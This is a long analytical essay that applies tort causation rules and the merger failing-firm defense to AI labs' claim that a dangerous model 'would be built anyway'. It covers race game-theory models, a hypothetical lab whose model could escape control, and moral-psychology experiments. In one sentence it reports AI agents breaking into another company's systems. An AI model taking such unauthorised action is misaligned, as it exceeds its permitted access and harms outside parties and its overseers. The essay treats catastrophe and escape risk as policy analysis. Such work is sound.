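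Spirit Airlines filed for bankruptcy in November 2024, emerged in March 2025 and filed again that August. It stopped flying on May 2, 2026. NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down, Leaving Thousands Of Passengers Stranded* (2026) reported that the airline had scheduled more than 4,000 US flights for the first half of May, with about 810,000 seats. Days after the shutdown, Spirit's lawyer apologised in bankruptcy court to Americans "who may now be priced entirely out", according to The Mining Journal's *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle to find budget alternatives* (2026).

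Many people concluded that Spirit failed because the government blocked its merger. Brownell (2026), in *Joe Biden And Donald Trump Crushed Spirit Airlines In Rare Bipartisan Effort*, blames the Biden administration for opposing a merger that might have saved the airline, and President Trump for demanding a 90 percent stake in return for a $500 million loan. Reason's *How both Biden and Trump helped kill Spirit Airlines* (2026) also criticises both administrations, but accepts that no single factor was wholly responsible.

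The other explanations are at least as plausible. Reuters' *Spirit Airlines shutdown forces thousands of US employees to reset careers* (2026) noted that jet fuel had become more expensive by the time Spirit closed. In Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse*, lawyers at Cleary argue that Spirit chose to carry on with "business as usual" in its first bankruptcy, when the law would have let it make much deeper changes to its operations, and that this may have led to the second bankruptcy and the closure. Nobody could have known in January 2024 what fuel would cost in 2026 or what a bankruptcy plan would contain. Spirit's closure therefore doesn't show that it was already bound to close when Young made his decision.

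A failing-firm defense would probably not have worked if JetBlue and Spirit had raised it. Spirit could still pay its bills in 2023, and it had already turned down Frontier, a buyer that would have kept it a low-cost airline. Spirit had agreed to merge with Frontier in February 2022, before JetBlue offered more. Spirit's directors warned that the authorities might well block a sale to JetBlue, but the shareholders preferred the higher price. Frontier made a new offer in January 2025, during Spirit's first bankruptcy, and Spirit rejected that too. Frontier and Spirit competed on many routes, so their merger would also have raised competition problems.

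JetBlue also might not have saved what passengers valued about Spirit. It planned to take seats out of Spirit's planes and fly the planes as part of its own, more expensive airline. People who wanted the cheapest possible ticket would have lost Spirit either way, and blocking the merger let them keep it for two more years. Spirit's employees have a better case that the ruling hurt them, because JetBlue would have needed many of them to fly and maintain those planes.

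Some of Spirit's assets have left the airline industry. A court approved the sale of its data to Google, according to ch-aviation's *US court approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*. Other airlines can use Spirit's planes and airport slots, which matter far more to competition.

### iRobot

Amazon agreed in August 2022 to buy iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The European Commission objected that Amazon could make it harder for rivals to sell vacuum cleaners on its website. The companies abandoned the deal on January 29, 2024, before the Commission made a final decision. No authority ruled on whether iRobot was a failing firm, and the companies are not known to have argued that it was.

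iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Its new owner was Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built most of its robots and had bought up its debt. After that, iRobot was quiet in the United States for several months. Davis (2026), in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*, described the launch of five new models in July as the first signs of life there since the bankruptcy. In September iRobot (2026) announced another, the Roomba Duo, which consists of two robots.

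Someone who argued in January 2024 that iRobot would go bankrupt without Amazon would have been right, but customers have not lost the Roomba so far. The failing-firm tests treat bankruptcy and the loss of a product as separate claims because a firm can go bankrupt while its products stay on the market. iRobot's shareholders lost their investment, but its new owner is still using its brand and designs to compete. Some Americans may dislike that the new owner is Chinese, but that is a different objection from saying that a competitor has disappeared.

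The failed deal probably contributed to the bankruptcy. In 2023 iRobot borrowed $200 million to keep operating while regulators reviewed the deal. When the deal collapsed, Amazon paid it a $94 million termination fee, but iRobot still had most of the debt and announced it would cut almost a third of its staff. If Amazon had never made an offer, iRobot might have cut costs or looked for another investor a year earlier. So even if blocking a merger leads to a bankruptcy, the company might have avoided it if nobody had proposed the merger.

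### How often such claims are right

Nobody can calculate a reliable success rate for the failing-firm defense in the United States. Fishkin and colleagues point out that the American agencies usually don't say why they closed an investigation, so they may have accepted some claims without disclosing it. In one public example, the FTC chose not to challenge a rival's 2009 purchase of a Texas hospital because the hospital's finances had deterred the only other interested buyer.

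The European Commission first accepted the defense for a struggling division of a healthy company in 2013, when it accepted two such claims within six weeks, one for a German oil refinery owned by Shell and the other for Olympic (Competition Policy International, 2015). National authorities accept some claims too. Greece's authority allowed one ferry company to buy another, although the merger might create a dominant company on some routes, because the company being bought met all three conditions (Hellenic Competition Commission, *Clearance of the notified concentration Attica Anek*).

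A success rate would measure how often companies persuade the authorities, not how often their forecasts are correct. Checking the forecasts would require following the companies whose claims the authorities rejected, and no authority appears to publish a count of what happened to them. Olympic, Deliveroo and Waste Control Specialists all lasted longer than predicted. But three cases are far too few to estimate how often such predictions are wrong, and these three are well known partly because something surprising happened in each.

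Even a complete count would show only what happened to the companies whose claims were rejected. Suppose twenty companies claim to be failing. The authority rejects twelve of the claims, and three of those companies close within two years. There may have been a less harmful buyer for all three, in which case the authority was right to reject their claims, so the closures don't prove that it was wrong about a quarter of the companies it turned down. The authority believes the other eight companies and lets them merge, so nobody can find out whether they would have closed. Any of them might have recovered, as Deliveroo did.

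The authority's decision also affects the outcome researchers would count. Rejecting the claim made Valhi look for another buyer, which helped Waste Control Specialists survive. Losing the Amazon deal left iRobot with debts it could not repay. Waiting for a decision also changes the evidence. Fishkin and colleagues observe that a company's ability to survive a long investigation may suggest that it is not about to fail. This inference is reasonable when the company has been covering its own costs, but less so when the buyer or a lender has been funding it in the hope of approval.

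Authorities can sometimes avoid relying on a single forecast by approving only part of a deal. When the American milk company Dean Foods went bankrupt in 2019, the Department of Justice looked at its plants separately. It made one buyer, a national dairy cooperative, give up three plants, but let a rival dairy, Prairie Farms, buy others because nobody else had bid for them and they would have closed.

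When the supermarket chain Penn Traffic went bankrupt, the FTC feared that the bankruptcy court would liquidate the stores if a competitor, Tops, had to wait for a full investigation before buying them. It let Tops buy them immediately, on the condition that Tops keep every store open during the investigation and then sell any that the FTC was worried about. In 2010 the FTC ordered Tops to sell seven. The FTC had less need to predict what would have happened to each store without the sale, but the arrangement depended on being able to separate the stores again afterwards.

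## The two legal tests turned into questions for AI decisions

Tort judges and merger authorities have both had to decide whether to believe people who say that a harm was coming anyway. They developed their rules separately but ended up asking many of the same questions. Most of these can also be put to a company that wants to train or release an AI model, or to a government that wants to allow chip sales.

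### Nine questions for an inevitability claim

1. Who exactly would take the step instead? A railway that blames another fire for the damage has to prove where that fire came from. "China" or "the industry" is no better an answer than "some other fire". The developer should name a company or project that has the chips, the money and the intention.

2. When would they take it? A failing firm has to show that it will run out of money in the near future. Merging companies also sometimes argue that new competitors will enter the market and replace the competition their merger removes. According to the US Department of Justice, such entry has to be "timely, likely, and sufficient", and it has to come before the merger does any damage. Someone who says only that a rival will get there eventually hasn't answered this question.

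3. Would the harm be the same in size and kind? In tort law, a defendant escapes paying only if the plaintiff would otherwise have suffered the same loss. In merger law, a newcomer has to match at least one of the merging firms in scale, strength and durability. A rival's model that is weaker, or that only a few customers can use, would probably do less damage.

4. Would the other actor's conduct also be wrongful? Under the no-worse-off limitation, a lab that neglects safety gets no excuse from a rival that would neglect it too. It might have an excuse if the rival would take every reasonable precaution and the same harm would follow anyway.

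5. Is the other actor independent of the one making the claim? A wrongdoer may escape responsibility if someone else later steps in and deliberately does the harm. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this applies only if the earlier wrongdoer did not supply the later one's motive. Under the European Commission's draft merger guidelines, a firm similarly cannot rely on a decline it caused itself. A rival may be hurrying only because the lab is. It may also rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and then it needs the lab's model to exist first.

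6. Did the actor look in good faith for a less harmful alternative? A failing firm has to look for other buyers before it claims to be failing. A lab could ask the rival whether it would wait, ask the government to hold both companies to the same rule, or train a smaller model.

7. Who has to prove the claim? In tort and merger law, the burden usually falls on the defendant or the merging firms once someone else has shown that the conduct did harm or probably will.

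8. What evidence would show that the claim is false? Judges look for behaviour that doesn't fit it. In the US Supreme Court's *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), Justice Douglas asked why the *Star* would have agreed to share its profits with a newspaper "on the brink of collapse". A lab that thinks a rival is close should state in advance what it would expect to see if it were wrong. For example, the rival might fail to rent enough chips by a certain date.

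9. When must someone check the claim again? The two Tucson newspapers made their agreement in 1940 for 25 years, and in 1953 they extended it to 1990. Justice John Harlan thought the Court should have concentrated on the extension. By then both papers had made a profit every year since 1940, so neither could claim to be failing. An AI company should likewise produce fresh evidence before each new step, since a claim that justified training a model may be out of date when the company wants to release it.

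### An excuse and a reason for choosing

Tort judges mostly look back at an injury and decide who has to pay for it. *Causation, Counterfactuals and Probabilities in Philosophy and Legal Thinking* (G'sell, 2016) says that lawyers use the idea of a cause mainly to explain what happened and assign responsibility, and less often to predict. Merger authorities look ahead and decide whether to allow a merger. American merger law aims to stop restraints on competition "in their incipiency" (quoted in Collins's course notes, *Merger Antitrust Law*, 2026), so a merger can be illegal before it has hurt anyone.

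An inevitability claim can be relevant to deciding whether to allow a release even if it wouldn't excuse the release afterwards. Suppose a lab negligently releases a model, and criminals use it to break into 100 hospitals. The lab then proves that a more careless rival would otherwise have released a model that led to 150 break-ins. This would not excuse the lab in tort law. But a government deciding beforehand whether to allow the release would want to know that it could prevent 50 break-ins, if the lab's model really would keep the rival's out of use, and whether the government could stop both companies instead.

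So the same claim can fail as an excuse and still be a good reason for choosing one course over another. People easily confuse the two. *If not me, then who*, a psychology paper, proposes a model that predicts people will hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. But the railway in *Kingston* had to pay even though it was completely replaceable.

Criminal law has a defense for people who cause harm to prevent something worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as somewhat puzzling that the defense can cover defendants who merely hastened a harm that was about to happen anyway. For example, a climber might cut the rope of a companion who is certain to fall and would drag three others down. The best justification is that this saves the three. If nobody else were on the rope, the fact that the companion was doomed would be a much weaker justification.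 A lab that uses this reasoning has to show that its step would prevent something worse, not just that a rival would do the same thing.

### Objections to borrowing from the law

An obvious reason to doubt the comparison is that courts and AI developers have different aims. Much of tort law exists to decide who should compensate an injured person. Wright stresses that people owe nothing under tort law until they have injured someone, however dangerous or blameworthy their conduct. A lab deciding whether to train a model wants to avoid the injury, so rules about compensation can mislead it. For example, whether a rival is at fault affects what the lab would owe, but not how much the rival's victims would suffer.

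Most of the nine questions don't depend on compensation, though. Even if nobody ever sues, a lab needs to know who would act, when, and how much harm would follow. Scholars also disagree about how far the purposes of tort law and AI strategy differ. Legal economists think courts should impose liability to change future behaviour, as when making two railways share the loss from a merged fire leads both to fit spark guards. If they are right, tort law and AI strategy have much the same aim. Wright considers deterrence secondary to putting injustices right.

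Proof may also be impossible to get. Companies rarely publish their training schedules, and governments hide military projects. American judges faced a similar problem after Tamrock, a Finnish-owned maker of underground drilling rigs, proposed in 1989 to buy a competitor called Secoma. The government argued that the companies had to show clearly that new competitors would enter the market quickly and effectively. Judge Clarence Thomas (1990), in *U.S. v. Baker Hughes, Inc*, replied that this would require clairvoyance. He wrote that evidence about particular competitors' plans is "rarely available" because potential competitors have a strong interest in playing down the chance that they will enter.

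But the companies won on more than the claim that competitors might appear. The trial judge had found that buyers, who paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a rig, usually insisted on several confidential bids. The market was also tiny, with 38 rigs sold in the United States in 1988, so a single large order could take a seller from last place to first. The government's market share figures therefore meant little. Justice Potter Stewart made a related point in his dissent from the newspaper ruling, *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States*, where he argued that evidence other than failed attempts to sell a company could prove that nobody would buy it.

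A lab can also use indirect evidence, such as how many chips a rival has bought, who it is hiring, and how long it took to match earlier models. American merger authorities likewise start from recent examples of companies that entered a market or tried to. Such evidence supports only a probability, and the lab should state its conclusion as one. If a rival's project is so secret that the lab has no evidence about it, the lab doesn't know whether the project is six months away.

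Waiting for evidence can also be risky. If a careless rival is close, a lab that spends three months proving it may lose the lead it wanted to use for safety work. The FTC avoided a similar delay in the Penn Traffic bankruptcy by allowing a sale that it could partly undo later. A lab could set a fixed date for its decision and, while it gathers evidence, prepare its data, reserve chips and run small experiments. Keeping a decision reversible is harder when a lab releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run the trained parameters and nobody can take them back.

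No court could compensate people for an irreversible catastrophe. There might be nobody left to sue, and no company could pay for millions of deaths. This is a good objection to relying on damages, but it doesn't justify asking for less evidence beforehand. Court orders and merger control can both stop a step before it hurts anyone.

Criminal law may be a better guide than tort law for dangers to everyone. In *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies*, an email exchange with other scholars, Wright (2011) considers someone who fires a fatal shot at the same moment as a fatal lightning strike. He thinks the shooter has still committed a crime, because a crime is a wrong to the public as a whole. By the same reasoning, a company that deliberately broke a law against endangering the public could not excuse itself by proving that the disaster would have happened anyway.

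A lab may still object that its rival could just as easily cause the catastrophe. A rival's irreversible mistake would indeed be as bad as the lab's own, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether the lab should wait.

### How much proof to ask for, and from whom

How sure anyone should be before accepting an inevitability claim depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If people believe a false claim, the lab takes a dangerous step that nobody else would have taken. If they reject a true one, the lab holds back and the rival takes the step anyway, perhaps with less care. When these mistakes are equally bad, it is enough for the claim to be more than 50 percent likely to be true, which is the ordinary civil standard. When believing a false claim would be nine times as bad, the probability has to be above 90 percent. More generally, if believing a false claim does harm A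 and rejecting a true one does harm B, the probability has to be above A/(A + B).

A more dangerous step therefore needs more proof, unless the rival's version would be more dangerous still. If rejecting a true claim would be three times as bad as believing a false one, a probability just over 25 percent would be enough to accept the claim. The lower threshold gives a lab a reason to exaggerate how reckless its rival is, so the lab should have to support that part of the claim as well.

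Judges in merger cases require more evidence from the merging companies when the case against them is more compelling, a rule that *Demonstrating Absence of Anticompetitive Effects* quotes from *Baker Hughes*. The rule concerns the likelihood of harm, not its size, but both increase the expected harm from allowing a step.

Wright demands near certainty from tort defendants who claim the harm would have happened anyway, because they have already done something wrong. That isn't true of a lab that has yet to train its model. The reasons for holding the lab to a high standard are that the risk is large and that the lab benefits if people believe its "it would happen anyway" argument.

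Access to evidence should also affect who has to prove what. Section 28 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement covers cases where the plaintiff cannot reasonably find out which of several defendants caused the harm. The burden of proof on causation moves to the defendants if the plaintiff sues all of them and proves that each wrongfully created a risk and that at least one caused the harm.

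A lab knows far better than outsiders how its safety tests went, which alternatives it considered and why it wants to go ahead, so it should have to prove those things. It may know very little about a foreign military project. A government with intelligence on the project could check the lab's claim about it and publish a conclusion without revealing its sources. But governments in a race also have reasons to overestimate the other side. If nobody can check the claim, the doubt should normally count against whoever wants to take the step, especially when a short wait would leave other options open.

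### A rival that is "six months behind"

Suppose a lab called Larch is about to train a model that its safety team thinks could escape the lab's control. Larch's directors argue that a rival, Quill, is "six months behind", so the danger will come whatever Larch does.

They have at least named another developer, Quill. But the figure comes from Quill's last model, which matched one that Larch had released six months earlier. It doesn't show that Quill can afford to train the next model, or would do so if Larch didn't. And if the figure is right, Larch could delay the danger by about six months.

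Quill tests its models less carefully, so the harm might be worse if Quill went first. But if Larch's own carelessness hurts people, Larch cannot use Quill's carelessness as an excuse. Quill also depends on Larch. It trained its last model partly on outputs from Larch's model, and its chief executive has told investors that Quill must match whatever Larch releases. Without a new model from Larch, Quill would probably need more than six months.

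Larch hasn't asked Quill whether it would wait, or asked the government to restrain them both. Since Larch's own safety team has given good evidence of the danger, the directors have to prove that Quill would create the same danger anyway. They could start by finding out whether Quill has the chips for a training run of this size. If Quill still doesn't have them in three months, the directors should revise their estimate or drop the claim.

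The directors' claim therefore doesn't excuse training the model now. It is still a reason not to wait forever, because Quill may eventually train a similar model and would take less care. Larch could postpone the training for three months, use the time to improve its safeguards and offer Quill a joint delay, and then review the evidence again. If Quill refused and the original estimate was right, Larch would still be three months ahead.

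## Models and experiments on what one actor's restraint changes

Larch's directors could test their claim with numbers. Suppose that training the model carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and that Quill, which is less careful, would create a separate 3 percent risk if it trained its own. Quill is 90 percent likely to do so whatever Larch does. If Larch refrains, the total risk is 90 percent of 3 percent, or 2.7 percent. If Larch goes ahead, catastrophe is avoided only if neither project causes one, and the total risk rises to about 4.65 percent. Larch's decision to train therefore makes the total risk much higher, even though Quill is more dangerous and almost certain to act.

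Larch has a case only if its own training would stop Quill's. If going first cut the chance that Quill acts from 90 percent to 20, perhaps because Quill's investors lost interest, the total would be about 2.59 percent, barely better than refraining. To break even, Larch would have to cut that chance by almost three-quarters, to about 24 percent. Showing that a rival exists is much easier than showing that one's own action would displace it. Google, for example, kept building AI after Altman and Musk founded OpenAI.

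These calculations treat the two risks as independent. The labs might instead share a flaw in their methods, so that Larch's training goes wrong only in cases where Quill's would too. Larch would then add to the danger only if Quill didn't act, and the total risk would be 2.9 percent rather than 4.65 percent. "It would happen anyway" is therefore closer to true for a flaw that every developer shares than for accidents specific to one developer.

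Delay can matter more than any of this. If Quill acted a year later, and safety research in that year cut its risk from 3 percent to 2, refraining would leave a total risk of 1.8 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes a larger benefit from research. In its model, a year of research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. That would bring the total in Larch's case down to about 1 percent. Gan chose that rate to fit someone else's scenario, and nobody has measured it. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would increase the danger in the same model, because people would spend more months living with hazardous systems.

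### A race that nobody can leave

The best-known model of such a race assumes that somebody will finish it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

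A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" toward the rival. If *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/μ points. Winning instead of a rival is worth its safety level *s* times *e*. But the team also adds a percentage point of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that is more than 1, teams choose full safety. Every team choosing this safety level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

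When μ is 2, the most capable possible team has twice the advantage any team can get by dropping every precaution. For that value and an enmity of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
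| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has less chance of winning by being careful. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

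Information about rivals' capabilities increases risk because a leader who can see a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. At full enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. But a leader who is far ahead can be careful without losing the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* describes effects in both directions, since states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder.

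One team always builds the AI in the model, so it can show the effect of another team entering but not the effect of a pause. A founder who starts a third laboratory because two others will build AI anyway raises the risk in every column of the table. The model gives every team the same motives, so it does not cover a founder who argues that the new laboratory would be unusually careful. But a careful team would also have a lower score, making it less likely to win and therefore less likely to prevent the disaster.

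### When expecting a race causes one

In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each lab prefers to pause if the other does. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one lab, with higher being better.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pause | 3 | 4 |
| This lab races, the other pauses | 4 | 3 |
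| Both labs race | 2 | 2 |
| This lab pauses, the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the assurance game, a lab should pause if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to pause, and race if it thinks the chance is lower. Two labs that would both prefer to pause can end up racing because each has heard that the other will. Each can then cite the other's racing as proof that it was right. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, will.

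The game that labs are in depends on whether getting ahead is worth the extra danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If the states are evenly matched and don't rate a catastrophe as much worse than losing, both race. If they do rate it as much worse, they face an assurance game, and if they rate it as worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a pause easier to sustain.

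When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing. People who say that a rival would carry on regardless are describing this case. The leader still does better by pausing, because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway.

Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason to look closely at the team's claim that the world is moving towards a stable pause, though it doesn't affect the algebra. The claim is based partly on polls, including one from 2023 in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. That is less than half, and governments often act against even clear majorities.

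*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that competitors race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". It reasons that a catastrophe hurts everyone whoever causes it, so each player faces the same harm whether or not it acts, and the harm drops out of the decision. But this is true only if the catastrophe is equally likely either way. Larch's risk was 4.65 percent if it acted and 2.7 percent if it didn't, so the size of the catastrophe would matter a great deal to its directors. The paper's result is a mathematical version of the claim that the outcome is inevitable, and it needs the same evidence as other versions of that claim.

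*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma model for different reasons. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, when a government cites its opponents' speed as a reason to race, its own racing may be partly responsible for that speed.

Profit alone might sometimes restrain two competing firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced and by 10 percent if both kept pace with safety research. Keeping pace together is then worth more to them if racing carries a disaster risk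 above roughly 10 percent a year.

The firms might still race, because each gains by getting ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study when the risk is low, and that it stops being an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending partly on what each expects of the other, as in the assurance game. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information adds to the danger, but the teams in that model choose only once. Firms that can respond to each other can use what they see to punish cheating.

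Gan estimates how much one company could achieve alone. In the main version of the model, three labs race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three labs, this stage would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. If one lab adopted that pace and the other two changed nothing, the chance would be about 61 percent under the model's hazard formula. Gan finds that the other two would slow down somewhat, which lowers the chance further but still leaves it well above 6 percent.

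In this model, one lab's restraint helps, but much less than a rule covering all the labs. When one of three labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what a lab is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. Gan takes the 75 percent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the contest's strength so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't persuade anyone, but the gap between the effect of one lab's restraint and the effect of a rule for all labs is large enough that it would remain even if these assumptions were well off.

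### Would a pause persuade anyone?

All of these models leave out persuasion. Some supporters of a pause argue that if a leading AI company stopped training new models at great financial cost, others could no longer dismiss its warnings as marketing. Legislators who already wanted rules would have better evidence to cite, and rival companies would have to explain to their own staff how they could safely do what the leader could not. One company's restraint would then make others less likely to proceed, which is the opposite of displacement. If Larch's refusal cut the chance that Quill acts from 90 percent to 70 percent, the total risk would fall from 2.7 percent to 2.1 percent.

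Sceptics reply that much would depend on what the company published. If it announced only vaguely that its safety methods were inadequate, people would have to guess at its motives, and some would suspect it of trying to get its competitors regulated. Evidence that outside testers had confirmed would be harder to ignore, especially if it showed that other companies' models had the same problem. But competitors might also learn from that evidence how to build the dangerous capability.

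The company would also lose influence as it lost money. Its researchers could move to rivals, and without revenue it might be unable to afford the computers it needs for safety work. Governments might take years to respond, or respond with rules that had little to do with the danger. These are good reasons for a company, before pausing, to share its findings privately and ask whether others would stop too. But they don't show that a pause would have no effect, which is what "it would happen anyway" requires.

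Recent events provide only weak evidence. Fudenberg and Koh note that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's September essay, but such support requires little sacrifice. In July, Axios reported that the AI company employees who signed a petition for pacing said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but a company that stops to deal with its own accident gives its rivals less reason to stop than one that says nobody can build the next model safely.

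There is some laboratory evidence that people respond to a competitor's caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

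The experimenters had predicted that players would take fewer unsafe steps when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

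The experimenters looked for this pattern after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the study before anyone relies on the finding. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the study is better evidence of whether people imitate their competitors than of how they treat a danger that everyone shares.

### The replacement excuse in the laboratory

Economists have tested more directly whether people behave worse when they think someone else would do the harm anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 to let a healthy young mouse be gassed. Participants read a description of the killing and watched a video of it. Of the 124 who each decided about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money.

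Another 128 participants decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10, but all eight mice died if even one member agreed, so a participant's refusal could save the mice only if the other seven refused too. In these groups 58.6 percent agreed, a difference that would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if the grouping had no effect. At least one member of every group agreed, so all the mice died.

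The mice came from laboratories that had bred them for research and no longer needed them. Participants learned afterwards that all the mice would have died without the experiment. Participants who refused when deciding alone did save a mouse.

People who thought their own decision mattered were much less willing to kill. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that 17 participants guessed that nobody else in their group had agreed, and only one of them took the money. About 18 percent of those who were certain their choice would change nothing still turned down the €10.

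Participants underestimated how replaceable they were, rather than exaggerating it to excuse themselves. With 58.6 percent of people agreeing, the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2 percent, but about half the participants put it above 10 percent. If they had known the real odds, even more of them would probably have taken the money.

A second experiment, with 481 participants, had similar results. People chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, if anyone kept the money, the group's entire €120 donation was lost. More people kept the money when they decided simultaneously in groups than when they decided alone, and the groups became more selfish when they played again. In groups that decided in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that an earlier member had kept it, which meant the donation was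 already lost.

Social norms may limit people's use of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Bartling and Özdemir's *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (working paper 2017, published 2023) studied people who could turn down a profitable but selfish action, knowing that someone else might then take it. The working paper reported that people acted more selfishly when someone else could step in if no social norm existed, but did not use the excuse when a norm condemned the action. The published version says only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm has this effect.

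Other results suggest that norms are not always enough. Most people presumably think it wrong to kill a healthy mouse for €10, but participants in Bonn did so more often in groups. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports a market experiment in which people made trades that went against the prevailing norm mainly because they believed others would trade anyway. A norm against releasing a dangerous model might therefore help, but it would probably need enforcement once companies believed that others were breaking it.

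Adding another comparison can change the explanation for such findings. In a 2013 study, Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the study and got the same main result, but their further tests showed that playing repeatedly, rather than trading in a market, had caused it.

Even a perfectly reliable experiment of this kind could not settle the main dispute about AI, which is whether a rival would really replace a lab that held back. In the experiment, the researchers fix the answer by making one person's agreement enough to kill every mouse. The participants are also students playing for €10 in private, who cannot sign a treaty, publish evidence or lose their jobs. Shareholders and competitors watch a company for years, and a government can inspect, threaten and legislate. Firms may use the excuse that it would happen anyway more than students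 do, because billions of dollars depend on it, or less, because they can negotiate. The experiments do show that believing this claim makes many people willing to do things they would otherwise refuse.

### George, the bandits and the miners

Moral philosophers have long asked whether it is wrong to do something that would happen anyway. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with small children and poor health. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

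If only the consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams objected that this view makes people as responsible for what others do as for what they do themselves. George would have to abandon the convictions he has built his life on whenever someone else's plans made it useful. Williams still thought consequences mattered. In a companion case, soldiers are about to kill twenty prisoners but will spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

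George's colleague makes the comparison version of the argument, as politicians also do. Falk et al. quote Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, telling Parliament in 2016 that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would rapidly take its place and care less about humanitarian law. If a more enthusiastic replacement developed weapons that killed people, George's integrity would not help them. But George's only evidence about what the replacement would do comes from his colleague, who wants him to take the job.

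The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

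Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts even when it is too small to notice. This answers a different excuse from the one George hears, because each bandit removes a hundred beans that would otherwise have stayed in the bowls. A lab that adds its own separate risk to everyone else's is like one of the bandits, so it cannot call itself replaceable just because its share is small.

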